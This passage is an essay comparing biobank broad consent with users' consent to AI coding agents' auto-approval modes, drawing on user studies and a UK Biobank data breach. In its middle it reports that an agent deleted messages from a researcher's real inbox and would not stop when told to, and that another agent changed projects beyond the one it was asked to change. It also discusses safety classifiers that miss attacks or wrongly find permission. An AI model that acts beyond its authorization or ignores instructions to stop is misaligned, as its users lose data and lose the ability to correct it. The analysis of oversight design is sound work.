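Agents have the same difficulty, because a rule against "deleting" works only if a person or program recognizes a deletion. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories such as spending, sending and deleting, so that a user can set one rule for a whole category. A language model sorted the tools by their names, descriptions and the inputs they accept. On 100 tools it had not seen before, it chose exactly the same set of labels as human judges for 69. Yan then simulated a user who had forbidden each category in turn. The rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Many of the tools were ambiguous on purpose, so the figures would probably be better for an ordinary collection.

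### Choosing in advance when to be asked

Under meta-consent, people also choose how they want to be asked for consent. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, tested a smartphone app that offered Danish adults four options for each kind of data and each kind of research: never allow it, ask every time, ask rarely, or always allow it. All except "ask rarely" correspond to the "never", "ask" and "allow" of an agent's standing rules.

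The main argument in its favour is that each donor can choose the arrangement they want. Some want to give once and hear nothing more, and others want to decide about every project. Ploug and Holm also want to prevent consent from becoming a habit. Their app estimated for users how many requests their choices would produce and how much those choices would restrict research.

The category strongly affected people's answers. Of the 221 respondents, 41% chose "always allow" for their patient records and almost as many chose "ask always". For private commercial research, 62% wanted to decide every time, compared with 30% for public research. Very few refused a whole category.

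More than three-quarters of users found the choices easy to understand, but the researchers did not test their understanding. Only 22% of the people invited completed the app, and half of the users spent less than 40 seconds on the page where they decided how four kinds of health data could be used in future. In *The ethics of biobanking*, Manson (2019) thinks "meta-consent" is the wrong name for what he calls consent à la carte. He argues in *The biobank consent debate* that it doesn't solve the problem of consent in biobanks. Ploug and Holm have replied that his account of its costs is incomplete.

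*Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* contains the most developed criticism of consent menus. However detailed the menu is, somebody still has to judge whether a new use falls within what the person chose. People faced with too many choices may also accept everything without reading, which makes their consent a blanket consent by default.

Sheehan and colleagues also question whether participants should design the menu at all. An airline passenger decides whether to fly but not where the plane goes, while a customer in a sandwich shop rightly picks every filling. They think medical research is more like the airline, because it is a common effort that depends on expertise and would suffer if each participant reshaped it. This is a reasonable argument about biobanks, but it has little force against Maya, because she is running her own shop with her own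 money, and nobody else's project fails if she sets unusual terms. The worry about long menus still applies to her, since she switched on auto-approval after only eleven prompts.

### What donors choose

*One-time general consent for research on biological samples* (Wendler, 2006) reviewed 30 studies of what more than 33,000 people thought about consent for research on their samples. Most were willing to consent once. A published response to the paper gives the share as 79% to 95%, depending on the study, but disputes Wendler's conclusion. Wendler used the surveys to decide which consent form to offer, and everyone could still refuse to sign it, so the majority was not consenting on behalf of the rest. According to *Ethical Issues in Research with Human Biological Samples*, a summary of his project at the US National Institutes of Health, a small number of people did not want researchers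 to use their samples at all.

These people were not agreeing to blanket consent. The wording Wendler proposes in the supplement to *One-time general consent* requires an independent committee to find each study ethical and no more than minimally risky for the donor. It limits research by risk and oversight and names no field. The European Board would probably find that too vague, at least for identifiable data.

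In other surveys, more people want to be asked each time. Relias Media's *Many want consent options in biobanking* reports an American survey of more than 8,000 people in which 48% would give broad consent at the start and 42% wanted researchers to contact them about each study. In *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse*, 82% of respondents agreed to consent to a broad range of research questions, but when they had to choose, 30% preferred to know the specific question first. Much of the disagreement between surveys may arise because people accept arrangements they don't prefer. Most people will consent once if that is what researchers offer, but a large minority would rather have the choice each time.

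### What people choose for agents

Yan's main experiment tested whether people protect themselves better when they make the rules in advance. Yan recruited American adults online in August 2026, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed the answers of 113 people. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, as it sorted their email, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. The task required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond it: a phone call to the airport, $12 of travel insurance, a $25 lounge pass, a public post about the trip, the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, a check of the user's bank transactions, and a check of their private messages.

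One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model reviewed the actions, letting eight through and sending ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Members of the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

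| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of those actions approved when the user saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

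The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Of the 148 such actions that went through in this group, people approved 133 and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Both private-information actions went beyond the task, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked them without blocking anything the task needed, but only ten of the 35 people chose that rule. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups.

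One possible explanation for these results is that people find a prompt less alarming when they have asked for it themselves. They also saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the approval rates in the table do not compare exactly the same decisions. Yan cannot tell which features of the three designs made the difference.

The way Yan recruited people also weakens the comparison. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, which was much smaller than the others. More than half of its 35 members were added this way. Among the 94 people from the randomized round, the standing-rules group again blocked the least, 25 percentage points less than the people who approved every action, but it had only 16 members. In the full sample, after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the standing-rules group still differed significantly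 from the group that approved every action, but not from the automated-review group.

The setting was also artificial. No real money or messages were at stake, the simulated day was short, and there were only four categories. Most importantly, users may want an action that goes beyond the task. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and a person who agrees to buy the lounge pass when asked has consented to that purchase. Some approvals seem less considered, however. When participants had said before the task that the assistant should never do a certain thing, and later saw a prompt about it, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

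"Ask" seems to postpone a decision without setting a limit. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. "Never" rules also have a drawback, since participants' rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. Yan suggests narrower rules that depend on the recipient or the amount, so that users can settle ordinary cases in advance and keep "ask" for unusual ones.

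### What belongs to other people

No rule Maya writes can permit the agent to wrong someone else, because her consent sets aside only her own claims. Biobanks have met this problem in research on groups. A finding about schizophrenia or inbreeding among the Havasupai who gave blood also reflects on members of the tribe who didn't. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* calls this group harm, and points out that it can happen when researchers remove donors' names but keep the group's name. The tribal council's narrower permission addressed this harm, but Wendler's proposed wording does not, because it limits only the risk "to you".

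An agent affects other people far more directly, so Yan's classification of tools records whether an action affects only the user's own affairs or also other people, money or the physical world. Even reading can involve others, since a user's private messages include what her friends told her in confidence.

The agent can do some things that involve strangers without their consent. For example, Maya may open a customer's order to see where to send a lamp, and she can have the agent do it for her. A useful drafting rule is that the agent may do to other people only what Maya could properly do to them herself.

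Even that rule may be too permissive for personal data. Customers who gave a lamp shop their addresses for delivery might reasonably expect it to share them with a delivery company, but perhaps not to pass its whole customer list to an outside AI service. Maya cannot consent for them by choosing "allow", and if the agent exposes the list, she will owe them an explanation.

### Maya's limits

Suppose Maya rewrites her authorization before she goes to bed. She first states its purpose, which is to make the shop faster and keep it running until Monday. Then she sorts what the agent can access.

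| | Allow | Ask | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and images | Edit and test on a copy; publish changes that she can undo | Change prices or the checkout page | Remove products |
| Money | Up to $60 in total for extra server capacity that she can cancel on Monday | Up to $200 for the same | Any other purchase |
| Backups and records | Make new backups | Delete temporary files over a set size | Delete or alter backups or order records |
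| Messages | Write drafts | Send a reply to a customer who has written to the shop | Write to customers as a group; post in public |
| Customers' data | Read an order to draft a reply to its buyer | Correct a customer's address | Copy data out of the shop's own systems |

The agent has to ask before doing anything the table doesn't mention. Without that rule, the table would be a blanket permission with a few exceptions, as it was for actions outside Yan's four categories.

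Maya has kept the "ask" column short because she will be asleep for part of the weekend and impatient for the rest of it. The $60 limit follows Yan's suggestion about amounts. It covers the most likely expense in advance, so a prompt for more will be rare enough for her to notice. The "never" column lists actions that she can't undo or that could hurt her customers. One drawback is that if the site goes down on Saturday night, the agent can draft an apology to two hundred people but can't send it, so they will hear nothing until she wakes up. She can change any of these rules while she is awake. She may also find something she has missed in the lists developers publish of things users should never grant.

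Maya also has to turn the table into settings wherever she can. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. An agent may fail to follow a written instruction, but it can't spend more than $60 on a payment card with that limit, or delete backups through a hosting login that lacks permission to do so. Maya can enforce most of the money and backup rows this way. The message limits are harder to enforce because an email account that can send one reply can usually send two hundred, so she may decide to give the agent an account that can only save drafts.

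## Telling people what they are agreeing to, and checking that they understand

Maya set her own limits, so she knows what they are. Most people who use auto-approval rely on limits that a company set, and know only what the company tells them about them. Regulators and doctors have worked out in some detail what a biobank should tell its donors, which gives a standard for judging what companies tell their users.

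### What a biobank has to disclose

A 2017 revision of the Common Rule, the American regulation on federally supported research with people, introduced broad consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), researchers can use it to ask a participant about later studies when they ask about the first one. It covers only the storage and reuse of identifiable samples and information. Maloy and Bass (2020), in *Understanding Broad Consent*, give the example of an asthma drug trial, which needs study-specific consent because researchers do something to the participants. Auto-approving an agent's actions is more like the trial, so consent that is enough for a biobank is only a minimum for an agent.

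Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), researchers who ask for broad consent have to tell the donor:

- the foreseeable risks and expected benefits, how far they will keep her records confidential, and that she may refuse or stop at any time without penalty
- the general types of research that scientists may do, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit them
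- which samples and information they may use, whether they may share them, and what types of institution or researcher may work with them
- how long the biobank may keep and use them, which can be indefinitely
- that she will not hear the details of particular studies, and that she might have refused some of them
- that she may not receive results that matter for her health
- whom to contact with questions, or if the research harms her

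The researchers must warn her that she might not be told about particular studies or health results, unless they plan to tell her. Where relevant, they must also mention commercial profit and whole-genome sequencing. For some low-risk research, an ethics committee may approve an ordinary consent form that omits required items, but it may not omit or change any item required for broad consent.

Maloy and Bass think researchers can describe future research in broad categories, because listing every conceivable study would be impossible and would not help donors. The exception is research that may raise ethical, religious or cultural objections, such as work with embryonic stem cells, which they advise researchers to name. This advice would have helped the Havasupai donors. Nobody could have told them in 1990 which studies would follow, but researchers could have mentioned mental illness and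 migration as possible topics.

The international standard is the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016). It makes consent to "multiple and indefinite uses" valid only if the donor has adequate information about a list of subjects that overlaps with the American one. The list includes the biobank's purpose, the risks, privacy protection, any commercial use, the rules of access, and governance arrangements such as who is responsible, how long the biobank keeps the material, when it will contact donors again and how it handles complaints. The list may change, because the Association is revising the Declaration. Experts met three times between December 2025 and June 2026, and a fourth meeting is scheduled for September in Oslo.

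Each document leaves out something the other requires. The Common Rule does not oblige researchers to explain who will choose among future studies, which matters most if the donor's consent amounts to letting someone else decide. The Declaration does, but it does not require telling the donor that she might have refused some of the studies, as the Common Rule does. Together they require the biobank to disclose the kinds of use, how long they may go on, who decides, and that she won't hear about each study. The staff know all of this on the day she signs, even though they don't yet know what any of the future studies will be.

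The admission about refusals is easy to overlook because it contains no information about research. Its purpose is to stop a donor from assuming that she would approve of everything, or that someone will ask her if she wouldn't. In Keren and Lev's terms, it replaces an error, like Maya's about her agent, with ignorance that the donor is aware of.

### What two companies tell their users

Claude Code shows users a notice the first time it starts a session in auto mode by default. In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session. In VS Code, it stays on the screen until the user dismisses it. The notice links to a documentation page where Anthropic warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety" and does not replace review of sensitive operations. OpenAI describes Codex's reviewed setting in *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026 version). The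 table compares the two companies' documentation with what a biobank would have to disclose.

| What a biobank would disclose | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of use | Present: more than 40 kinds of action blocked by default, and a shorter list of those allowed | Present: four kinds of danger the reviewer checks for; actions inside the sandbox run without review |
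| What the agent can reach | Present: edits in the project folder, and most files for reading | Present: normally the project folder, with no network access |
| Foreseeable risks | Partly: no guarantee of safety, but no indication of how likely harm is | Partly: a warning that hostile text online can mislead the agent, but no indication of how likely harm is |
| Who decides | Present: a classifier, with the model named | Present: a reviewer agent, with a published policy |
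| How long it lasts | Partly: one session or every new session, with no end date | Missing |
| That the user won't hear of each use and might have refused some | Partly: routine prompts stop; nothing about refusals | Partly: some actions skip review; nothing about refusals |
| That the user may say no | Present: how to switch modes | Present: the user approves requests unless she changes the setting |
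| Whom to contact after harm | Missing | Missing |

Both companies explain their systems well enough that a programmer who reads either page will know what the reviewer checks for and which actions it never reviews. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the dangers in plain language, such as sending private data to untrusted destinations or taking destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. But neither company makes the admission about refusals, which would take one sentence.

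The Common Rule also requires language that the donor can understand, and whether a notice meets that requirement depends on who reads it. Anthropic's list of blocked actions includes "Production deploys and migrations." A programmer knows that this means putting changes on a live website. Maya would need someone to tell her that the classifier may stop the agent from publishing a faster version of her shop, which is the job she gave it. No entry on the list is specifically about spending money, which she would want to know about first.

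Some companies explain more clearly how long a permission lasts. The data company Snowflake tells users of its coding agent that a change of approval mode applies to the current chat and all future ones "until you change it back", and to every project on the same machine. A person who changes a setting in one chat would not guess this. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* explains that closing the window does not withdraw a permission given for a session, because it can still apply when the user resumes that session. Telling users how long permissions last does not settle whether they should last that long.

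Warnings about unchecked auto-approval tend to be stern and short. VS Code tells people to enable global auto-approval only if they understand the security implications. This leaves users to judge their own understanding, and someone who has misunderstood the implications may not realize it. Anthropic goes further with Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode. Before first using it in an interactive session, people have to accept responsibility, in a dialog, for actions taken without permission checks. Claude Code exits if they decline, and doesn't normally show the dialog again once they accept.

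American researchers could not put some versions of that dialog in a consent form. The Common Rule, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids consent wording by which participants give up legal rights, or appear to, or release researchers from liability for negligence. The rule doesn't apply to software companies, and accepting responsibility may not amount to such a release. But the user still learns only who will bear the loss, not what the loss might be.

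### Stating a risk without naming the action

A company can estimate the chance of harm over a whole task without knowing which action will cause it. Suppose that every action has the same probability *p* of causing serious harm, such as lost orders or leaked addresses. Suppose also that the actions are independent, so that one going wrong makes it neither more nor less likely that another will. The chance that one action does no serious harm is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* actions all do none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one serious harm is therefore

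1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Maya's agent works from Thursday night until Monday morning. If it acts about every two and a half minutes, *n* is about 2,000. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the risk is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. Both inputs are illustrative, and changing them can change the risk a lot. If *p* were ten times smaller, the risk would be about 2%, and if ten times larger, about 86%.

A notice that gave only the one-in-10,000 risk per action would be true but misleading, because that risk sounds negligible. A permission prompt has the same defect, since it leads the user to consider one action when she is accepting a whole weekend of them. Maya needs to know that the risk over the weekend is 18%.

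Treating harmful actions as independent is a simplification. They probably come in clusters, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may repeat one mistake forty times. For the same *p*, clustering makes it less likely that anything goes wrong over the weekend, but it means more harmful actions on average when something does. Whatever the pattern, the chance of at least one harm can't be more than *n* times *p*, which is 20% here. A cautious drafter can quote that upper limit without assuming independence.

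Actions also differ greatly in risk. Reading a page of code is almost harmless, and most of the 2,000 actions may be like that. If only 40 carried any real risk, at 1 in 200 each, the total risk would again be about 18%. So it would help Maya more to hear how often the agent is likely to delete, spend or publish something than how many actions it will take.

In practice, users have no good figure for *p*. Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 7% of a set of staged attacks, but warns against treating this as the miss rate in real use, and a miss rate doesn't measure how often an agent attempts something dangerous. Until companies can publish a better number, they could say that they don't know the probability and describe the worst plausible outcome. Limits on the authorization make that outcome easier to describe. If the agent's card stops at $60, the company can tell Maya the most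 it can spend without knowing a probability.

### Whether people understand

The Common Rule does less to ensure understanding than disclosure. An ordinary consent form has to begin with a concise summary of the key information and present everything in a way that helps people understand it, but the Code of Federal Regulations exempts broad consent from both requirements. Researchers seeking broad consent still have to use understandable language, provide the information a reasonable person would want, and give the donor time to think and a chance to discuss it, though they don't have to check whether she understood.

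Laura Beskow and colleagues (2017), in *Improving biobank consent comprehension*, tested whether a shorter, simpler form helps people understand what they are agreeing to. In a national online survey, they randomly gave people either a traditional biobank consent form or a simplified one, then a quiz. People who read the simplified form understood the arrangement as well as the others but no better, even in the group with the least education, which the researchers had expected to benefit.

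Scores did improve when people who got a question wrong had to reread that part of the form and answer another question on the same subject. Scores rose with both forms and at every level of education, although people with the least education still had difficulty. The participants were taking a survey and were not deciding whether to give blood. Still, the result suggests that if a company shortens its notice, it will save users time without necessarily informing them better, and that asking them a few questions would do more to inform them.

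Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on auto-approval. The closest evidence is about what people believe they understand. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, between June and August 2026, and then surveyed 115 others about the interview findings.

In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, 24.3% said they partly did, and 0.9% said they didn't. The interviewees were much less confident, and almost half described partial understanding or none. They were often sure of what they could see, such as a changed file, but unsure how the agent decided what to do, when it would ask permission, or what happened to their data. One interviewee understood only "the output of what it's giving me."

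Yet 62.6% of the same 115 respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed to be doing. The two groups add up to more than the whole sample, so at least 41 people both claimed full understanding and expressed this doubt. These answers can be consistent, since someone can understand how an agent works in general and still distrust its account of a particular job. But that understanding is incomplete for the purposes of consent, because it doesn't extend to what the agent is doing at the time.

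The interviews contain examples of the gap. One practitioner approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent had stayed within its permissions, and the practitioner understood those permissions but not how the agent would use them.

People were clearer about what they would refuse. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 61.7% would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never let it have email or other personal information (Maya gave her agent her email on the first evening), and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights.

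These refusals are hard to reconcile with how auto mode works. By default, Anthropic allows the agent to read .env files, where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys, and to send those credentials to the services they belong to. The agent often needs to do this to test a program, so the rule is reasonable. But many of the people who say they would never allow access to sensitive data may allow it whenever they work in auto mode. The survey can't show how many, because it didn't record which permission modes they used. It does show why a company should name the few uses that people are most likely to object to, as Maloy and Bass advise for stem cells, before the forty or so that they would not want anyway.

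Salerno and colleagues point out that people usually overrate their understanding. They recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and Reddit groups about AI agents, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. All the participants work in software, so the results are weak evidence about shopkeepers, who have even less knowledge to rely on. When asked what would help, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions, and 47.7% wanted more transparency in general. Several interviewees had stopped reading the agent's explanations because there was too much to read, so adding more would probably not improve understanding.

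The researchers also suggest that permission prompts should show whether and how the user can undo an action. This would also suit a notice about auto-approval, because it would show Maya which actions she can check on Monday and which she has to think about on Thursday.

### When the setting is already on

In March 2026, a programmer who wanted auto mode in a terminal had to start Claude Code with a special option and then select the mode. When auto mode became the default in August, Anthropic said it would show a notice to people who had never set a mode. People who had chosen a different mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

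Anthropic thus treated an earlier choice as binding until the user changed it. The Common Rule protects refusals similarly. If researchers ask a person for broad consent and she refuses, an ethics committee cannot later waive the need for her consent to store or reuse her identifiable samples.

People who had never chosen anything are a harder case. Nobody pressured them, and in a terminal they can leave auto mode by pressing two keys together. They never actively agreed, though, because continuing to work after a line of text appears at the top of the screen is very close to silence. Microsoft advises people to choose settings of this kind deliberately, but a person who finds the setting already on has had no occasion to do so.

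Anthropic's main argument for the default is that people protect themselves badly when the agent asks for permission. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after fifty or more prompts.

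In the formula for Maya's weekend, the illustrative risk with no checks was 18%. It would fall to about 16% if a person reviewed all 2,000 actions and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, and to about 2% if the classifier caught 89% of them.

This calculation assumes that the catch rates from the experiment hold for any kind of harm, which is doubtful. The testers worked in a test environment, and a person guarding her own shop might be more careful. The dangerous commands were also obvious, whereas the classifier's known failures include cases where it recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had allowed. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and the two groups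 may have been doing different work.

It also counts in the company's favour that it has to start new users in some mode. Manual mode was a default too, and few people had chosen it either. If a default needs the user's consent, manual mode never had it. If manual mode was acceptable because asking the user is safer, evidence that asking is less safe counts against manual mode.

This is a good defence of the default as a safety measure, but it doesn't show that users have authorized what the agent does. A manufacturer doesn't need buyers' agreement to fit a kettle with a switch that turns it off when it boils dry. But when an agent in default auto mode deletes something its user needed, the company can't reply that she consented to deletions. It has to argue that the default was reasonable and that the classifier's mistake was excusable. Anthropic accepts that auto mode doesn't eliminate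 risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic also compared its classifier with the weakest form of human review, in which people answer one routine prompt after another. It didn't test an arrangement like Copilot's Assisted mode. If people saw only the doubtful requests, they might catch more, and each approval would be closer to a real decision. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because, by its own account, Team and Enterprise users who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

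Codex's starting settings are more selective. When it opens in a folder under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, OpenAI recommends letting the agent edit files without asking. In other folders it recommends read-only access. The default is permissive roughly where the user can undo the result. Such a default relies less on the user's consent because she can usually reverse changes she dislikes. For purchases, messages and deletions, a company should wait for her to choose.

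Choosing can also be too easy. In Manual mode, when Claude Code asks permission to run a shell command, the answers may include ["Yes, and switch to auto mode"]. This is a real choice, but the user gets it while she is trying to dismiss a prompt, and she isn't asked to confirm it. Under the Common Rule, researchers should seek consent in circumstances that give people enough opportunity to consider the decision. Maya doesn't have that opportunity after eleven prompts late on a Thursday evening.

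### A notice for Maya

A company could put everything she needs on one screen:

> Until Monday at 9 a.m., the agent will work on your shop without asking you before each step. It can publish changes that you can undo, spend up to $60 on extra server capacity, read orders and draft replies. It won't do the things you have ruled out, such as deleting backups, and it will ask you before doing anything else. It will probably take about 2,000 actions. You won't hear about most of them beforehand, and you might have refused some. A second program checks the riskier actions and sometimes makes mistakes. We don't know exactly how likely serious damage is. At worst, your shop could go offline on your busiest weekend, or customers' details could leak. You can stop the agent at any time, or go back to approving each step. If something goes wrong, you can contact us at this address.

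The company should then ask her three questions. Can the agent spend money while you're asleep? Can it write to all your customers? Will you always hear about website changes before the agent makes them? If she gets one wrong, she sees that part of the notice again and answers a new question on the same point, as in Beskow's experiment.

If she gets it wrong a second time, the company could have the agent keep asking her about the kind of action she misunderstood, since the authorization already has separate rules for separate kinds of action. If she still thinks the agent can't spend money without her, it should ask before it spends any. Refusing her the setting altogether would be harsh, and letting her continue would make checking her understanding pointless.

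## Deciding who checks each new action

Maya's notice tells her that a second program checks the riskier actions and sometimes makes mistakes. By accepting the notice, she lets the agent make some decisions and that program make others, so the value of her authorization depends on how well actions are checked. A blood donor similarly signs once, never sees most of the studies that use her blood, and relies on other people to compare each one with what she agreed to.

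### Agreeing to be governed

The title of Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord's 2015 editorial, *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*, gives their view of what the donor agrees to. It fits Sheehan's argument that a donor can let others choose for her.

*The evolution of withdrawal* says that a biobank donor transfers her blood, her data and the right to judge how researchers may use them, who may share them and for what purposes. She has little or no contact with the researchers, so the biobank's staff, policies and committees act as intermediaries, and she consents to that arrangement. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* adds that because the donor is trusting a governing group, she must have thought about whether to do so, not just received the information.

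In a typical biobank, a researcher who wants samples applies for them. An access committee checks that the project fits the biobank's purpose and rules. An ethics committee considers whether the project is acceptable and whether the donors' consent covers it. Either committee can refuse. If both agree, the researcher's institution signs a contract on how it will use and protect the material.

UK Biobank divides the work differently. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026), an outside ethics committee approved the biobank as a whole in April 2021, and the biobank decides on each study application. The committee's approval depends on the biobank vetting applicants properly.

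If consent to a biobank is consent to its governance, a donor can complain if the committee never looked at a study, but not merely because it chose one she dislikes. She can also complain if the biobank approves everything, because then the check she agreed to doesn't exist. *Better governance starts with better words* (Lensink, Jongsma and colleagues, 2022) quotes international guidelines from 2016 on this point: "the ethical acceptability of broad informed consent relies on proper governance".

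### What makes broad consent "deep"

A study can be well designed, safe and useful, and still be something the donors never agreed to. Mikkelsen and colleagues therefore want every review to include a separate, compulsory step solely to decide whether the study falls within the consent. The biobank's administrators could do this, or in some cases a regional or national ethics board.

Reviewers need something to compare the study with, so the consent form has to name the values that will guide the biobank's choices and any kinds of research it excludes. Mikkelsen and colleagues accept that this has drawbacks. A firmly drawn scope will exclude some studies that donors would have allowed if asked. Reviewers also never consult individual donors, so they will sometimes approve a study that one of them would have refused. Mikkelsen and colleagues therefore ask biobanks to pay particular attention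 to minority views.

The other half of "deep" consent is regular news, which would go to every donor whether or not she asked for it. A person who has forgotten that she is in a biobank can't use her right to leave. Mikkelsen and colleagues consider the objection that donors would tire of the letters, and reply that people can ignore a newsletter, unlike a request for a decision. They also reject writing only when something important happens, because the biobank would then have to guess what its donors find important.

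Lensink, Boers, Bredenoord and colleagues think this still asks too much of consent. They believe the long-term problems of biobanks call for governance in which the people who gave tissue have a continuing say, not for "deep" consent or any other kind. The criticism has some force, because Mikkelsen's donor can read the letter and then stay or go, but she can't get the committee to change its mind. Sheehan and colleagues would leave such decisions to experts, for the same reason that passengers don't choose where a plane goes. That reasoning doesn't apply to Maya's own shop.

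Mikkelsen's separate step is the part most worth copying for AI agents. Whether an action is dangerous and whether Maya permitted it are different questions. Renting $90 of extra server capacity is harmless, but she asked the agent to check with her before spending more than $60. Taking an unsold lamp off the website might be sensible, but she has ruled it out. A reviewer that answers both questions with one verdict can easily treat the absence of danger as permission. When Anthropic's classifier failed, it usually made the related mistake of finding permission where there was none.

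### What a checker needs

A checker stands in for someone who can't be there. If Maya could watch every action herself, she would not be working for the other side, she could say no, she would know what she wanted, she would remember what had happened, and she could change her mind about the rules. A substitute should come as close to this as it can, which gives five tests:

- The checker is independent of whoever wants the answer to be yes.
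- It can refuse, and its refusal stops the action.
- It applies criteria that the person could have read when she agreed.
- It keeps a record of its decisions that she can inspect.
- She, or people like her, can influence the criteria and object to how the checker applies them.

Most of these are also among the principles that Sheehan and colleagues set for a research governance body, which include expertise, independence, openness and representation. Representation means that patients and members of the public take part alongside the scientists. This could have helped the Havasupai, because a member of the tribe on the university's ethics committee would have known what a study of schizophrenia meant to the people whose blood it used.

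*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* proposes giving each sample a digital record of its planned and past uses, which the biobank would update whenever a researcher used the sample. Donors wouldn't have to do anything, but a language model would explain the entries to any who asked. An AI agent's user needs a similar record, which would be much simpler to keep because software can log each action as it happens.

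### How UK Biobank's checks failed

UK Biobank's reviewers had approved the insurance projects that Barn criticized, so they accepted a wider range of research than the donors' leaflets described. Later controversies concerned what happened to the data after a committee had given approval.

In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a group promoting "race science" said it had obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank replied that the group's statements could not be relied on as fact and that the newspaper's account was inaccurate. It said that participants had agreed to health research in the public interest, that it does not allow race science, and that it would immediately cut off any researcher if there was evidence of misuse. But such evidence was hard to get, because until mid-2024 approved researchers could download most of the data to their own computers, under a contract to delete it when the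 project ended.

In April 2026 someone emailed UK Biobank, asking for anonymity, to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The biobank found two more listings. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* reports that the data covered all 500,000 volunteers but did not include names, addresses, dates of birth or health-service numbers. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

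UK Biobank's (2026) investigation, published in June, traced all three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account. The third case involved two more hospitals, and the biobank banned the institutions and investigators concerned.

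By then most researchers had to work on the biobank's own online platform. Rules and technical controls restricted downloads of individual donors' data, but researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked them for such data. UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and the health service to keep family doctors' records off the platform until there was a check on what left it. But it kept the platform open without that check for the data already there.

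On the five tests, the access committee did have power to refuse applications, but nothing could block an export. Study-specific consent would not have helped either, because a donor's approval of a heart study at a named hospital would not have stopped a stranger with a borrowed password. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Jennifer Viberg Johansson (2026) conclude that governance has to continue after access is granted, with technical safeguards such as logs tied to institutions that answer for what happens. Continuing oversight would add to the review of applications, not replace it. Segerdahl (2026), in *Health data infrastructures require more continuous governance*, thinks the incident probably harmed no one but agrees that it exposed a weakness.

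The inquiry was only partly independent. Its five members included the chair of the committee that approves access and the chair of the biobank's ethics advisory committee, and the biobank's own lawyer acted as secretary. Two members came from outside the board, and an independent risk expert advised the group. Even so, the members found that UK Biobank had been too slow to police researchers and to contact participants. They also admitted that they had little opportunity to verify the facts independently. The board accepted their nine recommendations. The biobank would have to report incidents to a board committee within 24 hours, be able to write to every participant on the same day, and delete old downloaded copies, with audits to confirm the deletion.

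Outside oversight was weak at the time. The ethics committee's five-year approval was due for review in the month of the incident, but the biobank had requested and received a six-month extension. The Health Research Authority then began investigating whether there had been a serious breach of the approval.

UK Biobank closed the platform and said it would stay closed until every export could be checked, by hand at first and by software from early 2027. On November 13 the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that the platform had been closed for about half a year. It had passed a review by an outside security company, and the biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. UK Biobank noted in June that few participants had asked to withdraw. They may still have trusted it, or a letter about "de-identified data" may have given them too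 little information to act on.

### Automated review by the same tests

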